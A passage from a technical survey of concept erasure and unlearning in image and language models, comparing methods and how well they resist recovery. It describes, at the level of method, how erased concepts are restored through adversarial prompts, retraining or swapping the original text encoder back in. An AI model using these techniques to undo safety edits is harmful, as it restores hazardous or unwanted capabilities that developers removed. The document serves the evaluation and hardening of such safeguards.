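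The targets also penalise real forgetting. In the earlier numerical example, the unconditional prediction was 0.2, the prompted one 0.8 and the ESD target −0.4. A model that had never learned the concept would predict about 0.2 even when the prompt named it, for a squared error of 0.36. To reach −0.4, the model has to identify the concept's direction and move its prediction the opposite way. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* illustrates this by amplifying the difference between the two predictions tenfold and decoding it into a picture, in which the patterns of the style were visible. ELM's target has a similar property, since lowering the probability of the tokens an expert would choose requires some information about which tokens those are.

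If the weakness came mainly from a target that requires knowledge of the concept, a target that requires none should hold up better. SDD has such a target, the prediction for an empty prompt (0.2 in the example). In tests by Suriyakumar and colleagues, training on unrelated pictures restored far fewer erased objects with SDD than with ESD. But SDD performed poorly in other ways. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, it left 80.4% of the erased celebrities recognisable before any further training, and when the researchers used it on unsafe content, the model could no longer produce any images. They also describe ESD as matching the unconditional (empty-prompt) prediction, so the two methods they tested may have differed less than the published formulas do.

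For text, Gandikota and colleagues replaced ELM's target with a random one. Zephyr's cybersecurity score still fell from 44.3% to 28.7%, which is 91% of the drop with the real target. Its biology score fell only to 57.9%, which is 19% of the drop with the real target. For cybersecurity, almost any disturbance hides the answers, while for biology most of the drop depends on the real target. Attacking the model trained with the random target would show whether guidance also affects how easily the answers can be recovered.

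### What the unchanged weights still hold

Part of the question needs no experiment for ESD-x, because this variant changes only the cross-attention layers, the network's "gateway to the prompt". With those layers switched off, the original and edited models would produce identical pictures from the same noise. The edit therefore preserves whatever the image-forming part of the network encoded about Van Gogh's brushwork.

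This doesn't prove that the whole concept survives, because cross-attention also contains matrices that translate a word's vector into visual features, and those matrices may store some of what "Van Gogh" means visually. But textual inversion sends its vector through the same edited matrices and still recovered 65.9% of objects, so they can't have lost very much. If the argument is right, ESD-x should also do worse than ESD-u when an attack supplies the beginning of the picture, and it did in the completion probe.

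ESD-u instead leaves the cross-attention layers unchanged, so the word "church" sends the same signals into the network as before. But it changes the weights that form the picture, and these could in principle have lost the ability to produce churches. Only experiments, such as those with added noise, can show that they haven't. Both variants leave the text encoder unchanged, which is why an attack like Ring-A-Bell can prepare its prompts without using the edited model.

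ELM falls somewhere between the two. Zephyr's 28 unchanged layers keep whatever facts they held, but all text passes through the four edited layers. Each layer adds its output to its input, so information from the first three layers can reach the later ones, but only with the edited layers' additions. We know from the unchanged weights that part of the knowledge survives, but the Hindi filler was needed to show that a prompt can reach it.

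Even the edited layers keep most of their old behaviour. ELM's correction to a matrix W has the form BA, where A reduces the input x to four numbers. If all four are zero, then

(W + BA)x = Wx

and the edit has no effect. For an input of 4,096 numbers, this holds across 4,092 of the 4,096 dimensions. Real text will rarely make all four numbers exactly zero, but a correction this narrow is poorly suited to rewriting a thousand specialist facts one by one. It is well suited to detecting a subject and pushing the activations aside.

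Two other findings by Gandikota and colleagues fit this explanation. Higher-rank adapters erased no better than low-rank ones, and the biology score dropped suddenly about halfway through training, then declined slowly. Learning a switch would produce such a drop, although multiple-choice scoring can also make a gradual change look sudden, because an answer changes only when a wrong option scores higher than the right one.

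### Methods without guidance fail in other places

If guidance were the cause, methods that don't use it should resist recovery. The table lists scores from the earlier experiments, first after erasure and then after the attack. The text rows show the best input attack and the best tampering attack in Che and colleagues' benchmark.

| Method | Guidance? | Attack through the input | Further training or tampering |
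|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, images | Yes | 0.2 → 60.1 (learned word) | 19.2 → 99.0 (unrelated objects) |
| UCE, images | No | 2.9 → 59.4 (learned word) | 2.3 → 3.0 (unrelated objects); 11.2 → 58.3 (erased objects) |
| ELM, text | Yes | 24 → 38 | 24 → 71 |
| RMU, text | No | 26 → 34 | 26 → 57 |
| Gradient difference, text | No | 25 → 27 | 25 → 67 |
| Representation Rerouting, text | No | 26 → 28 | 26 → 66 |
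| RepNoise, text | No | 29 → 30 | 29 → 65 |
| PB&J, text | No | 31 → 32 | 31 → 64 |
| TAR, text | No | 28 → 29 | 28 → 36 |

Methods without guidance clearly fail too, so guidance can't be the whole explanation. But ELM, which uses guidance, has the largest gain in both text columns, and the Hindi filler worked on it but not on RMU, so guidance may make an edit easier to get around with prompts. It doesn't necessarily do so, since CeFlune also uses guidance and held up better than ESD against attacks that don't change the weights.

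Resistance to prompts and resistance to training appear to be separate properties. The best input attack raised scores by only one or two points for five of the text methods, so a prompt test would rank them about equal. Tampering raised scores for the same five by 8 to 42 points. UCE shows the opposite pattern, since a learned word defeats it but training on unrelated pictures does not.

A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose the model's answer to a question x is s × k(x), where k(x) is the stored answer and s is a single weight that normally equals 1. The developer sets s to 0, so every output is zero and no prompt can extract an answer. An attacker then trains on one question whose stored answer is 5, using squared error and a learning rate of 0.02. The gradient for s is 2 × (0 − 5) × 5 = −50, so one step moves s back to 1. This restores every answer, including those the attacker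 never trained on.

Prompt attacks test how the edited weights respond to different inputs, while training attacks test how far the weights have to move before the concept returns. The two overlap, though. In Che and colleagues' benchmark, fine-tuning almost always did at least as well as the best prompt attack, so a text model that survives fine-tuning will probably survive prompts too. UCE is an exception only while the training pictures leave out the erased concept. Suriyakumar and colleagues found another hint that UCE blocks little beyond the concept's name. After they trained a UCE model on unrelated pictures, it drew an erased object when asked for a different one in about seven of 2,000 prompts (roughly 0.4%) where it hadn't done so before. Classifier errors could explain so few cases.

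All these methods edit a model that has already learned the concept, usually briefly and with a penalty for changing anything else. This shared approach is the best available explanation for their weakness to further training. The table can't prove it, because it has no row for a model trained without the concept from the start, and TAR shows that edits to a trained model can differ greatly in how easy they are to reverse.

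### A linear model of relearning

Suriyakumar and colleagues also tried to explain relearning mathematically. They replaced the diffusion network with a single matrix W, which predicts the noise ε in a noisy picture:

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

loss = average of ‖W x_t − ε‖²

Here x₀ is the clean picture, and α_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. The concept occupies a set of directions C (a subspace), and P_C keeps only the part of a vector or matrix that lies along C. The analysis assumes perfect erasure, in the sense that P_C W = 0. The gradients from the fine-tuning pictures span a second set of directions, S. The part of the gradient that points into the erased directions then satisfies

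‖P_C ∇L‖ ≥ 2 √(1 − α_t) · √γ

where γ measures the overlap between S and C. Whenever γ is above zero, further training pushes the weights back into C, and the push is strongest when the picture is noisiest.

How far a push moves the weights depends on the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. The best single step along the gradient has a length of at least

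‖P_C ∇L‖ / [2 (α_t λ + 1 − α_t)]

where λ is the largest variance of the fine-tuning pictures along C. At α_t = 0.9, the expression in round brackets is 9.1 for λ = 10 and 0.19 for λ = 0.1. The same gradient can therefore move the weights about 48 times as far when the fine-tuning pictures barely vary along the erased directions, which is just what one would expect of pictures that don't show the concept.

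Suriyakumar and colleagues' bound is too weak to support their conclusion that some resurgence is inevitable whenever the overlap isn't zero. They define γ as a smallest eigenvalue, so it reflects the direction in S that overlaps least with C. If S is a plane and C is a line inside it, S also contains a direction perpendicular to C, so γ is zero and the bound is vacuous, even though S contains all of C. The same happens whenever S has more dimensions than C.

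In this model, though, the overlap hardly matters. Working out the gradient exactly gives

P_C ∇L = −2 √(1 − α_t) · P_C

which doesn't depend on the fine-tuning pictures at all. The added noise points in every direction, so any training moves the weights in C.

It is less clear that this movement brings the concept back. For a single direction at α_t = 0.5, the ideal weight is 0.14 if the pictures vary along it with a variance of 9, and 1.41 if they don't vary along it at all, because anything along it is then noise and should be removed. A model that never learned the concept would therefore have a weight of 1.41, whereas the analysis treats a weight of 0 as perfect erasure. Fine-tuning on pictures without the concept moves the weight from 0 towards 1.41, and nothing makes it stop when it passes 0.14.

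The analysis shows that further training changes weights in the erased directions, but not that the model draws the concept again. Because it assumes that nothing survived the erasure, it can't be evidence that real edits leave knowledge behind. It has no prompts, so it can't explain why other people's faces bring back celebrities erased with ESD but not those erased with UCE. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether anything similar holds for nonlinear networks.

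### Guidance in models that build pictures from tokens

ESD and ELM differ in so many ways that we can learn little about the effect of model type by comparing them. Some image generators are an intermediate case because they produce pictures the way a language model produces text. Liquid, for example, represents a 512 × 512 pixel picture as 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192 and predicts them one after another.

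Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *OBLIVIATE*, applied ESD's target to such generators. They replaced the noise predictions with logits, the scores that a model converts into token probabilities:

target = z(p, ∅) − η [z(p, c) − z(p, ∅)]

where z stands for the logits, p is the part of the picture generated so far, c is the concept's prompt and ∅ is an empty prompt. Logits are log probabilities up to a constant, so this is also ELM's target with the plain model in place of the novice. The two methods become the same formula here.

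Copying ESD directly did not work. If the model generates one picture with the prompt and another without it, the two soon diverge, so the difference between their logits reflects much more than the concept. Training on that difference ruined Liquid's pictures well before it removed the Coca-Cola logo. Obliviate instead has the frozen model generate one picture under the concept's prompt, then computes the logits with and without the prompt on that same picture.

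It also trains on every token of the picture at once. This began to erase the logo within 20 steps, while training on one token at a time had achieved nothing after 40. Finally, it matches the whole probability distribution and not just the most likely token, because many different tokens can look almost alike. On Liquid, this reduced the damage to image quality. The Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) was 14.2 for the unedited model, 15.4 with this loss, and 23.2 when training aimed at single tokens.

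The table shows the percentage of pictures in which automatic detectors found the concept, before and after erasure.

| Model | Nudity, direct prompts | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell prompts | Gore | Coca-Cola logo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | 45.8 → 3.7 | 91.6 → 3.2 | 87.7 → 39.1 | 94.6 → 5.2 |
| Emu3-Gen | 45.9 → 5.0 | 82.1 → 11.6 | 86.9 → 56.8 | 98.7 → 4.1 |
| Janus-Pro | 62.1 → 18.1 | 55.8 → 1.1 | 94.7 → 77.8 | 87.8 → 0.2 |

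Nudity and the logo mostly disappeared, while gore often remained. Erasing several concepts at once was also harder. On Janus-Pro, merging the adapters for two object classes left no trace of either, but with five classes the detection rate averaged 47.6%.

The training prompt mattered a great deal. Obliviate reduced the logo's rate on Emu3-Gen to 4.1% with the prompt "Coca-Cola logo", but the rate stayed at 91.2% with a detailed description of white lettering on a red background. For nudity, by contrast, a long description worked far better than a short one (4.8% against 27.8% on average). *EAR* (2025), an earlier adaptation of ESD to this kind of model, had found single-word prompts insufficient, which fits the nudity result but not the logo result. In each case the erasure covered some ways of asking and missed others, as one would expect from a target that specifies the model's behaviour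 only for the prompts used in training.

The erased models were tested on two fixed lists of adversarial prompts, Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion. The Ring-A-Bell prompts work on this type of model, since they produced nudity in 91.6% of the unedited Liquid's pictures. But an attacker who searches for prompts against the edited weights can succeed much more often than one using a fixed list, as UnlearnDiffAtk did against ESD on Flux. Shakibania and colleagues leave adaptive prompt searches to future work, and their robustness tests don't include retraining.

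Obliviate might be more robust than ESD because it trains on pictures from the frozen model, so the edited model learns to continue pictures that already contain the concept. ESD's training latents, by contrast, drift away from the concept. Starting a picture with the original model's tokens and letting the edited model finish it would test whether this difference makes Obliviate more robust.

### Erasure in language models that denoise

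Diffusion language models are the reverse combination. They start with a row of masked positions and fill them in over several steps, in any order, so they produce text by a kind of denoising. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, introduced an erasure method for them called Masked Diffusion Unlearning. Its target is the model's own prediction for the same half-finished answer with the question masked out:

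P_target ∝ P(answer tokens | masked question, partial answer)^τ

At τ = 1, the target is the unprompted prediction, much like SDD's, and at τ = 0 it makes every token equally likely. Unlike ESD's target, neither requires the model to have learned the erased fact. When the researchers masked a question about an invented author but left the words "The author's full name is" in place, the model filled in a different name and birthplace.

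The method was tested on TOFU's invented authors with LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters. At τ = 0.5, the overlap between the model's replies and the correct answers fell from 0.884 to 0.098 for the erased authors, but only from 0.870 to 0.853 for the authors it was meant to keep. On Dream, which has 7 billion parameters, the overlap for erased authors fell from 0.954 to 0.158.

These scores measure suppression in ordinary use. They also cover only facts that the model had learned by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that some methods remove such facts more easily than knowledge from the original training. Researchers have since studied robustness in these models directly. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (October 2026) cites a conference paper that uses adversarial reinforcement learning to make erasure from them more robust.

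Diffusion language models would suit a direct comparison of the two literatures. An attacker can fill in part of the answer at any position, much as in inpainting, and can also rewrite the question or retrain the weights. Researchers could teach LLaDA and an ordinary language model of similar size the same facts, erase those facts from both, and then run all three attacks on each. This would isolate the effect of the architecture far better than comparing ESD with ELM.

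### Recognising faces after erasure

Vision-language models take pictures as input and answer in text. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) used 13 methods to make one such model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, stop naming three public figures, including the football manager Alex Ferguson. They used seven other people to check for unwanted damage. None of the methods uses guidance, but UNDIAL is similar to ESD and ELM. It trains the model towards its own predictions after lowering the scores of the tokens to be forgotten.

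The attacks were giving the model a vague hint about the person's career, retraining it on pictures of the erased people, and retraining it on unrelated pictures from PACS, a collection of photographs and drawings of ordinary subjects. Both kinds of retraining used the original model's answers. The table shows how often six of the edited models named the three erased people.

| Method | After erasure | With a hint | About 12 pictures of them | About 300 pictures of them | 200 unrelated pictures |
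|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | 0.3 | 1.0 | 14.7 | 96.3 | 27.3 |
| RMU | 46.0 | 79.3 | 77.7 | 92.0 | 71.0 |
| SLUG | 4.3 | 32.7 | 87.0 | 97.0 | 11.3 |
| RAZOR | 6.0 | 15.0 | 78.3 | 95.0 | 13.7 |
| HFRU-SFT | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 82.0 | 0.7 |
| Mmunlearner | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 45.3 | 0.3 |

The unedited model named the three erased people in 77.3% of cases, and in 89.7% with the hint, so the hint itself reveals something about the answer. Three hundred pictures could also teach a model three faces from scratch, and there is no comparison with a model that had never seen them. The column for a dozen pictures is more informative, especially alongside the scores for the seven other people. UNDIAL had damaged recognition of everyone, and the model could name those seven in only 2.7% of cases. After retraining on a dozen pictures of the erased three, it named the other seven in 64.9%. Pictures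 of Alex Ferguson don't show what Viktor Orbán looks like, so the ability to recognize the other seven must have survived in the weights.

As with the text methods, a hint in the prompt barely affected UNDIAL, but retraining had a larger effect. Training on 200 unrelated pictures brought recognition of the seven other people back to 97.1% and recognition of the three erased people to 27.3%. Unrelated pictures had a similar effect on ESD, even though the model tested with UNDIAL generates no images.

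In Lin and colleagues' full results, training on 200 unrelated pictures restored some forgotten knowledge for UNDIAL, RMU and a third method, WGA, although Lin and colleagues report that unrelated data does not restore it. The effect is easy to miss because larger training sets damaged the models. With 1,000 unrelated pictures, the UNDIAL model again named the erased people in 0.3% of cases, but it named the other seven people in only 25.3%.

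The two methods that held up best against small amounts of retraining edit fewer weights than UNDIAL, which changes all of them. HFRU-SFT trains only the vision encoder, on wrong labels, and Mmunlearner changes only the weights that matter most for the erased faces. UNDIAL seems to have blocked the naming of people in general. At least in this model, the choice of weights made a large difference to recovery with the type of model held fixed.

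## Can erasure be made to resist recovery, and what does it cost?

Most of the edited models in the earlier sections were not trained to resist recovery attacks. Hardened methods run an attack during training and adjust the weights to make it less effective. They also test whether editing a finished model can do more than hide a concept. It can if a hardened model resists attacks that were not used in training and still works well otherwise. If the model fails against a different attack, the hardening has prevented only one way of recovering the concept.

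### Training image models against prompt search

ESD's loss covers only the concept's name. In *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) replace the name with whatever prompt currently works best against the model. Each of the 1,000 training steps in their method, AdvUnlearn, has two parts. First, 30 steps of gradient descent find a vector that, placed in front of the concept's prompt, brings the edited model's noise prediction as close as possible to the original model's. Prompting4Debugging minimises the same quantity. Then one training step applies ESD's loss to the attacking prompt c* and adds a second term:

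loss = ESD loss at c* + γ × average of ‖ε_new(x, r, t) − ε_original(x, r, t)‖²

Here r is a harmless prompt, such as "a photo of" followed by the name of an object. The second term, which ESD lacks, keeps the model's predictions for 243 such prompts close to those of the original model.

The table shows the results for nudity. The last column gives the Fréchet inception distance (lower is better).

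| Training | Weights trained | UnlearnDiffAtk success | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited) | | 100% | 16.7 |
| ESD | Denoising network | 73.2% | 18.2 |
| ESD with attacks | Denoising network | 43.5% | 26.5 |
| ESD with attacks and harmless prompts | Denoising network | 64.8% | 19.9 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.5% | 59.1 |
| AdvUnlearn (attacks and harmless prompts) | Text encoder | 21.1% | 19.3 |

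Training the denoising network against attacks degraded its images, and preserving image quality lost most of the added robustness. Training the text encoder instead gave a much better trade-off between robustness and image quality. It also worked for other concepts. Compared with ESD, it lowered the attack's success rate from 36% to 2% for Van Gogh and from 60% to 6% for churches.

But this choice also means that AdvUnlearn doesn't remove the concept from the model. The denoising network keeps all its original weights, including whatever it needs to draw a church, so anyone with a copy of the model can undo the edit by putting back the original text encoder, which is public. Zhang and colleagues present the edited encoder as a part that developers can plug into other models. Without further training, it cut the attack's success from 95.7% to 16.2% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 90.1%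 to 61.3% on DreamShaper, a less similar model.

An attacker can also recover concepts without swapping the encoder. Concept Inversion, which learns a free vector, succeeded against AdvUnlearn in 24% to 48% of cases across six concepts, compared with 2% to 21% for UnlearnDiffAtk. Some of that gap may exist because the vector supplies part of the concept. AdvUnlearn's training is also slow, taking about 22 hours on one graphics card at 79 seconds per step. A version whose training attacks use a single gradient step takes about 3.4 hours, but UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds against it in 28.9% of cases.

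Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *STEREO*, use the attacks differently. Their first stage alternates between erasing the concept and finding a new vector that brings it back, using textual inversion on pictures from the original model. After several rounds the model resists attack but has lost much of its general ability, so they discard it and keep only the list of vectors. The second stage returns to the original model and erases the concept once, with a target that adds and subtracts the pulls of several prompts:

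target = ε(x, t) + sum of η_j [ε(x, p_j, t) − ε(x, t)]

The weight η_j is positive for "anchor" concepts that the model should keep and negative for the vectors found in the first stage. STEREO is therefore still self-conditioned erasure, with a target built by guidance, but it resisted textual inversion far better than ESD in Lu and colleagues' probes. So ESD's weakness to prompt attacks seems to come less from guidance than from training on a single prompt.

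STEREO resists recovery, but the same probes found that it damages unrelated objects. *SuMa* (2025) likewise finds that STEREO withstands Concept Inversion but reduces image quality. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a faster hardened method that erases a concept in four minutes, but Concept Inversion still defeats it.

### Training image models against later fine-tuning

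Meta-unlearning rehearses a different attack. In *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) start from an existing erasure method and add a loop. In each round, they copy the current model, fine-tune the copy briefly on pictures of the erased concept and measure how it performs. They then adjust the model itself so that the fine-tuned copy would have done worse. With θ for the model's weights and θ′ for the copy's, the added loss is

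−L(θ′; concept) − ζ [L(θ′; harmless) − L(θ; harmless)]

where L is the ordinary noise-prediction loss and ζ sets the weight of the second part. If the attacker takes one step of size τ, this is approximately

−L(θ; concept) + τ‖g_c‖² + τζ (g_c · g_h)

where g_c and g_h are the gradients of L for pictures of the concept and for related harmless pictures. The first term raises the model's error on the concept, much as gradient ascent does. The second shrinks the gradient that an attacker would follow, so relearning starts slowly. The third turns the two gradients against each other, so that relearning nudity makes the model worse at, say, drawing women.

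Gao and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which produced nudity for 97.2% of the test prompts before erasure. Each cell gives the rate without meta-unlearning, then with it.

| Erasure method | Before fine-tuning | After 300 steps on nude pictures | After 300 steps on harmless pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u, η = 1 | 6.3 / 0.0 | 53.5 / 38.0 | 14.8 / 4.2 |
| ESD on all weights, η = 3 | 6.3 / 0.0 | 59.9 / 35.9 | 14.8 / 5.6 |
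| SDD | 1.4 / 0.0 | 53.5 / 35.2 | 18.3 / 7.8 |
| UCE | 16.9 / 1.4 | 57.8 / 43.0 | 26.8 / 4.2 |
| RECE | 4.9 / 4.2 | 22.5 / 15.5 | 7.8 / 5.6 |

Meta-unlearning helped every method with little loss of image quality. With ESD-u, the Fréchet inception distance rose from 16.0 to 17.0. It looks useful against accidental recovery, when a user fine-tunes the model on harmless pictures, but it mostly just delays a deliberate attacker. The hardened ESD-u model reached 38.0% after 300 steps and was still rising, while the ordinary one passed that level between 100 and 200 steps. The damage to related concepts was also partly temporary. In a hardened UCE model, one step of fine-tuning left pictures of a "woman" without any human features, but within 12 steps women had begun to reappear, though in poor quality.

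### Does resistance to one attack carry over to another?

Meta-unlearning, which trains a model to resist fine-tuning, gave almost no protection against adversarial prompts. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 64.8% of prompts against the RECE model and 62.7% after meta-unlearning, a difference of three prompts if the test used the usual 142.

Evidence is mixed on whether training against adversarial prompts also helps a model resist fine-tuning. RECE starts from UCE's edit and hardens it against adversarial vectors. Fine-tuning on nude pictures raised its nudity rate to only 22.5%, compared with 57.8% for UCE, so the hardening may have helped. But RECE was not very robust in the prompt test. Its attack success rate of 64.8% is close to the 73.2% that Zhang and colleagues measured for ESD, yet ESD-u relearned nudity far more readily than RECE, so prompt resistance doesn't explain RECE's advantage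 well.

In CeFlune, a clearer case, Li and colleagues run the model with the concept's prompt and with an empty one, and find the linear layers whose outputs differ most. They then train those layers so that their outputs under the concept's prompt match the original model's outputs under the empty prompt. This made the model resistant to other attacks, but not to retraining.

### Hardening language models

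Tamper-resistant training (TAR) simulates fine-tuning attacks on a language model during training, much as meta-unlearning does for an image model. In Che and colleagues' benchmark, TAR withstood tampering but badly damaged the model.

Sharpness-aware training doesn't rehearse a particular attack. It asks the forgetting to survive any small change δ to the weights:

minimise over θ the largest value of L_forget(θ + δ) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

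The radius ρ sets how large a weight change the model is trained to resist. Fine-tuning can move the weights much further than ρ, so this objective offers no guarantee against a persistent attacker. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports that the objective only partly reduces relearning.

Their own method, JensUn, gets better results without simulating any attack. It trains the model to answer the unwanted questions with "No idea" and to keep its original predictions on other questions. Its main novelty is how it measures the distance between the model's prediction Q and the target P:

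JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) and the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) both measure how far one probability distribution is from another. Unlike KL, JSD has an upper limit, and it changes the model more gently at the start of training. If the model gives the target token a probability q, the gradient has size 2(1 − q) under KL and q(1 − q) log[(1 + q)/q] under JSD. At q = 0.001, these are about 2.0 and 0.007. KL therefore makes its largest changes at the start, when the model still matches the original and the loss that protects other knowledge has no gradient. With JSD, the erasure loss and the protective loss grow together, so training can run longer without ruining the model.

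Singh and colleagues tested JensUn on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, using 100 questions about five little-known historical topics, including the Cod Wars and the Salem witch trials. They counted a fact as remembered if the model correctly answered any of 15 rewordings of its question, with or without other questions before it. By this test, the original model knew 76% of the answers. The table shows four methods after 400 steps of erasure. The last column, measured before retraining, compares the edited model's general answers with the original's, where 0.50 means equally good.

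| Method | After erasure | After retraining on unrelated data | After retraining on related facts | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 1% | 48% | 53% | 0.15 |
| KL divergence | 2% | 43% | 51% | 0.38 |
| RMU | 11% | 14% | 23% | 0.36 |
| JensUn | 1% | 3% | 3% | 0.53 |

The length of the erasure matters. After only 200 steps, JensUn scored 0%, but retraining on related facts brought it back to 23%.

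In a harder test, Singh and colleagues retrained the model on the erased answers for two of the five topics, then tested it on the 60 questions from the other three. The model recovered 3 answers after 200 steps and 9 after 1,000. The test is close to Deeb and Roger's design, in which other erasure methods failed, and it tests knowledge the model learned in its original training. The result is the best evidence so far that editing a finished language model can make knowledge hard to recover without severely damaging the model.

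The evidence on JensUn doesn't yet establish that it removes the facts. The number of recovered answers was still rising with further training, and there was no comparison with a model that had never learned the facts. The model also has to recognise the right questions to answer them with "No idea". ELM also resisted most rewordings of its questions, but not the Hindi filler, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a change of language might expose weaknesses in JensUn.

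Erasure may also become less effective as the amount of knowledge to erase grows. On a dataset about famous people, increasing the number of people to erase from 10 to 20 raised the share of questions the model could still answer from 6.1% to 16.9%. This is a concern for hazardous biology, which includes far more information than 20 biographies.

ELM seems to have no published hardened version. A simple one would keep ELM's novice target but replace the erase loss with JSD. Testing it would show whether JensUn's advantage depends on its fixed reply or its distance measure.

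### Why a damaged model can look robust

A model that can no longer answer anything will do badly after a brief retraining attack, even if its weights still contain the erased knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) shows how easily this can make a relearning test misleading.

Researchers measured how much each edit had changed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For every weight, they calculated the average squared gradient, which shows how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight. They compared these values before and after each edit on hazardous text, harmless text from the same field, and Wikipedia articles. They then gave 11 edited models the same small amount of retraining.

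| Edited models | Change on hazardous text | Change on Wikipedia | WMDP points regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely changed (three methods) | under 0.1% | under 1% | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Changed but working (RMU, NPO and three others) | 6.1% to 7.6% | 0.2% to 2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Badly damaged (gradient ascent and two others) | 2.8% to 14.2% | 11.4% to 15.3% | 0.0 to 1.2 |

The barely changed and the badly damaged models look the most robust if judged only by the points they regained. The barely changed models had lost almost nothing, so they had little to regain. The badly damaged ones scored no better than guessing, and their perplexity on ordinary text had risen at least a hundredfold. The attack was too small to repair them, so their low recovery doesn't show whether the hazardous knowledge was still there.

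These labels describe particular edited models, not methods. The model edited with gradient difference is among the badly damaged ones here, but tampering reversed most of the erasure in Che and colleagues' version. RMU hardly changed the larger Qwen3-32B. The measure also does not locate knowledge, and Ataee and Triantafillou acknowledge that suppression as well as removal can change sensitivity.

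One safeguard would be to check whether retraining restores ordinary abilities. If general knowledge comes back but the erased subject does not, the result supports removal, but if neither comes back, it is weak evidence. For this reason, the resistance of TAR and of gradient ascent in image models is hard to interpret. JensUn's resistance is easier to interpret because its model worked nearly as well as the original before the attack.

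### Starting from fresh weights

The most direct alternative to editing a finished model is to remove the unwanted material before training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) did this for text about biological threats, training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered data. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens about biological threats over 10,000 steps, and filtering did not measurably harm unrelated abilities. In Che and colleagues' benchmark, fine-tuning on at most about 205,000 tokens completely undid ELM. The filtered models therefore withstood roughly 1,500 times as much text, although the models and attacks differ between the two studies.

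If the filter catches everything, the model never learns the subject and can serve as the control that most recovery experiments lack. Researchers could compare it with a model trained on the unfiltered data and then erased with ELM.

However, filtering requires the developer to choose the subjects in advance and pay for another full training run whenever the list changes. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt. Srivatsan and colleagues say that filtering often lowers image quality. It can also be incomplete, as it was for Stable Diffusion 2.0.

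Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's output, may offer some of the same protection with less compute. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first took a model that already had the unwanted ability and trained it to imitate an "oracle" model that had never been exposed to it. A few steps of fine-tuning still brought the ability back. The oracle's predictions contain no trace of the unwanted knowledge, so a flawed training target can't explain the recovery. This is the strongest evidence that the weakness comes from editing weights that have already learned the concept, and it suggests that a better target than ELM's novice would not be enough.

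However, a student that started from random weights and imitated an edited model learned the wanted abilities but not the unwanted ones. The edited model's ordinary output doesn't reveal the suppressed knowledge, so the student has nothing to learn it from.

Starting from random weights takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also developed UNDO, which mixes noise into the edited model's weights and then trains this damaged copy to imitate the edited model. Adding more noise makes the erasure more robust but requires more training. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the compute. UNDO also made erasure more robust on the WMDP benchmark.

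A developer distilling an ESD model would have to leave the concept's name out of the distillation or replace the ESD prediction for that name with the unconditional one. Otherwise, the student model would learn to copy ESD's reversed prediction, which encodes the concept's direction, and an attacker could reverse it again to recover the concept.

### Do neighbouring concepts set a limit?

Hardened methods often damage concepts close to the erased one. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* that no method can fully avoid this. They record a diffusion model's cross-attention activations for many prompts and treat each concept as a region in activation space. They define the overlap κ as the share of the erased concept's region that other concepts also occupy.

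Their proof makes two main assumptions. The first is that the probability of drawing a concept changes smoothly, by at most L times the change in the activations. The second is that erasure moves every activation in the concept's region by at least some minimum distance. If the edited model may draw the concept with probability at most ε, whatever the prompt, that distance is at least (1 − ε)/L. Other concepts share part of the region, so their activations move too:

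average movement for other concepts ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

Perfect erasure without any disturbance is then impossible whenever κ is above zero.

The last step of the proof depends on a regularity assumption, added in the full proof, that a real model need not satisfy. The assumption is needed because κ is a share of the erased concept's region, while the average is taken over the prompts for all other concepts. For horses, Wang and colleagues found seven neighbours and estimated κ at 0.81. In a vocabulary of 65 concepts, those seven are only about 11% of the others, so without the assumption most prompts could stay where they are.

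Activations can also change without making the model worse at drawing a concept. A model retrained from scratch could have completely different activations and still draw donkeys very well. The bound is therefore most relevant to edits that keep most of the original network, as ESD does.

Wang and colleagues compared 13 methods on dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles. The table shows five of the methods, and its last two columns are relative to the unedited model.

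| Method | Still draws the named concept | Draws neighbours | Draws unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 19.3% | 80.6% | 97.0% |
| UCE | 19.4% | 88.6% | 99.3% |
| TRUST | 5.8% | 76.4% | 98.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.5% | 71.5% | 99.4% |
| STEREO | 0.2% | 18.0% | 70.8% |

None of the 13 methods removed more than 90% of the concept while keeping more than 80% of its neighbours. The damage to neighbours was greater where the estimated overlap was larger. STEREO kept 32% of the neighbours of castles, where the overlap was 0.27, but only 2% of the neighbours of dogs, where it was 0.89.

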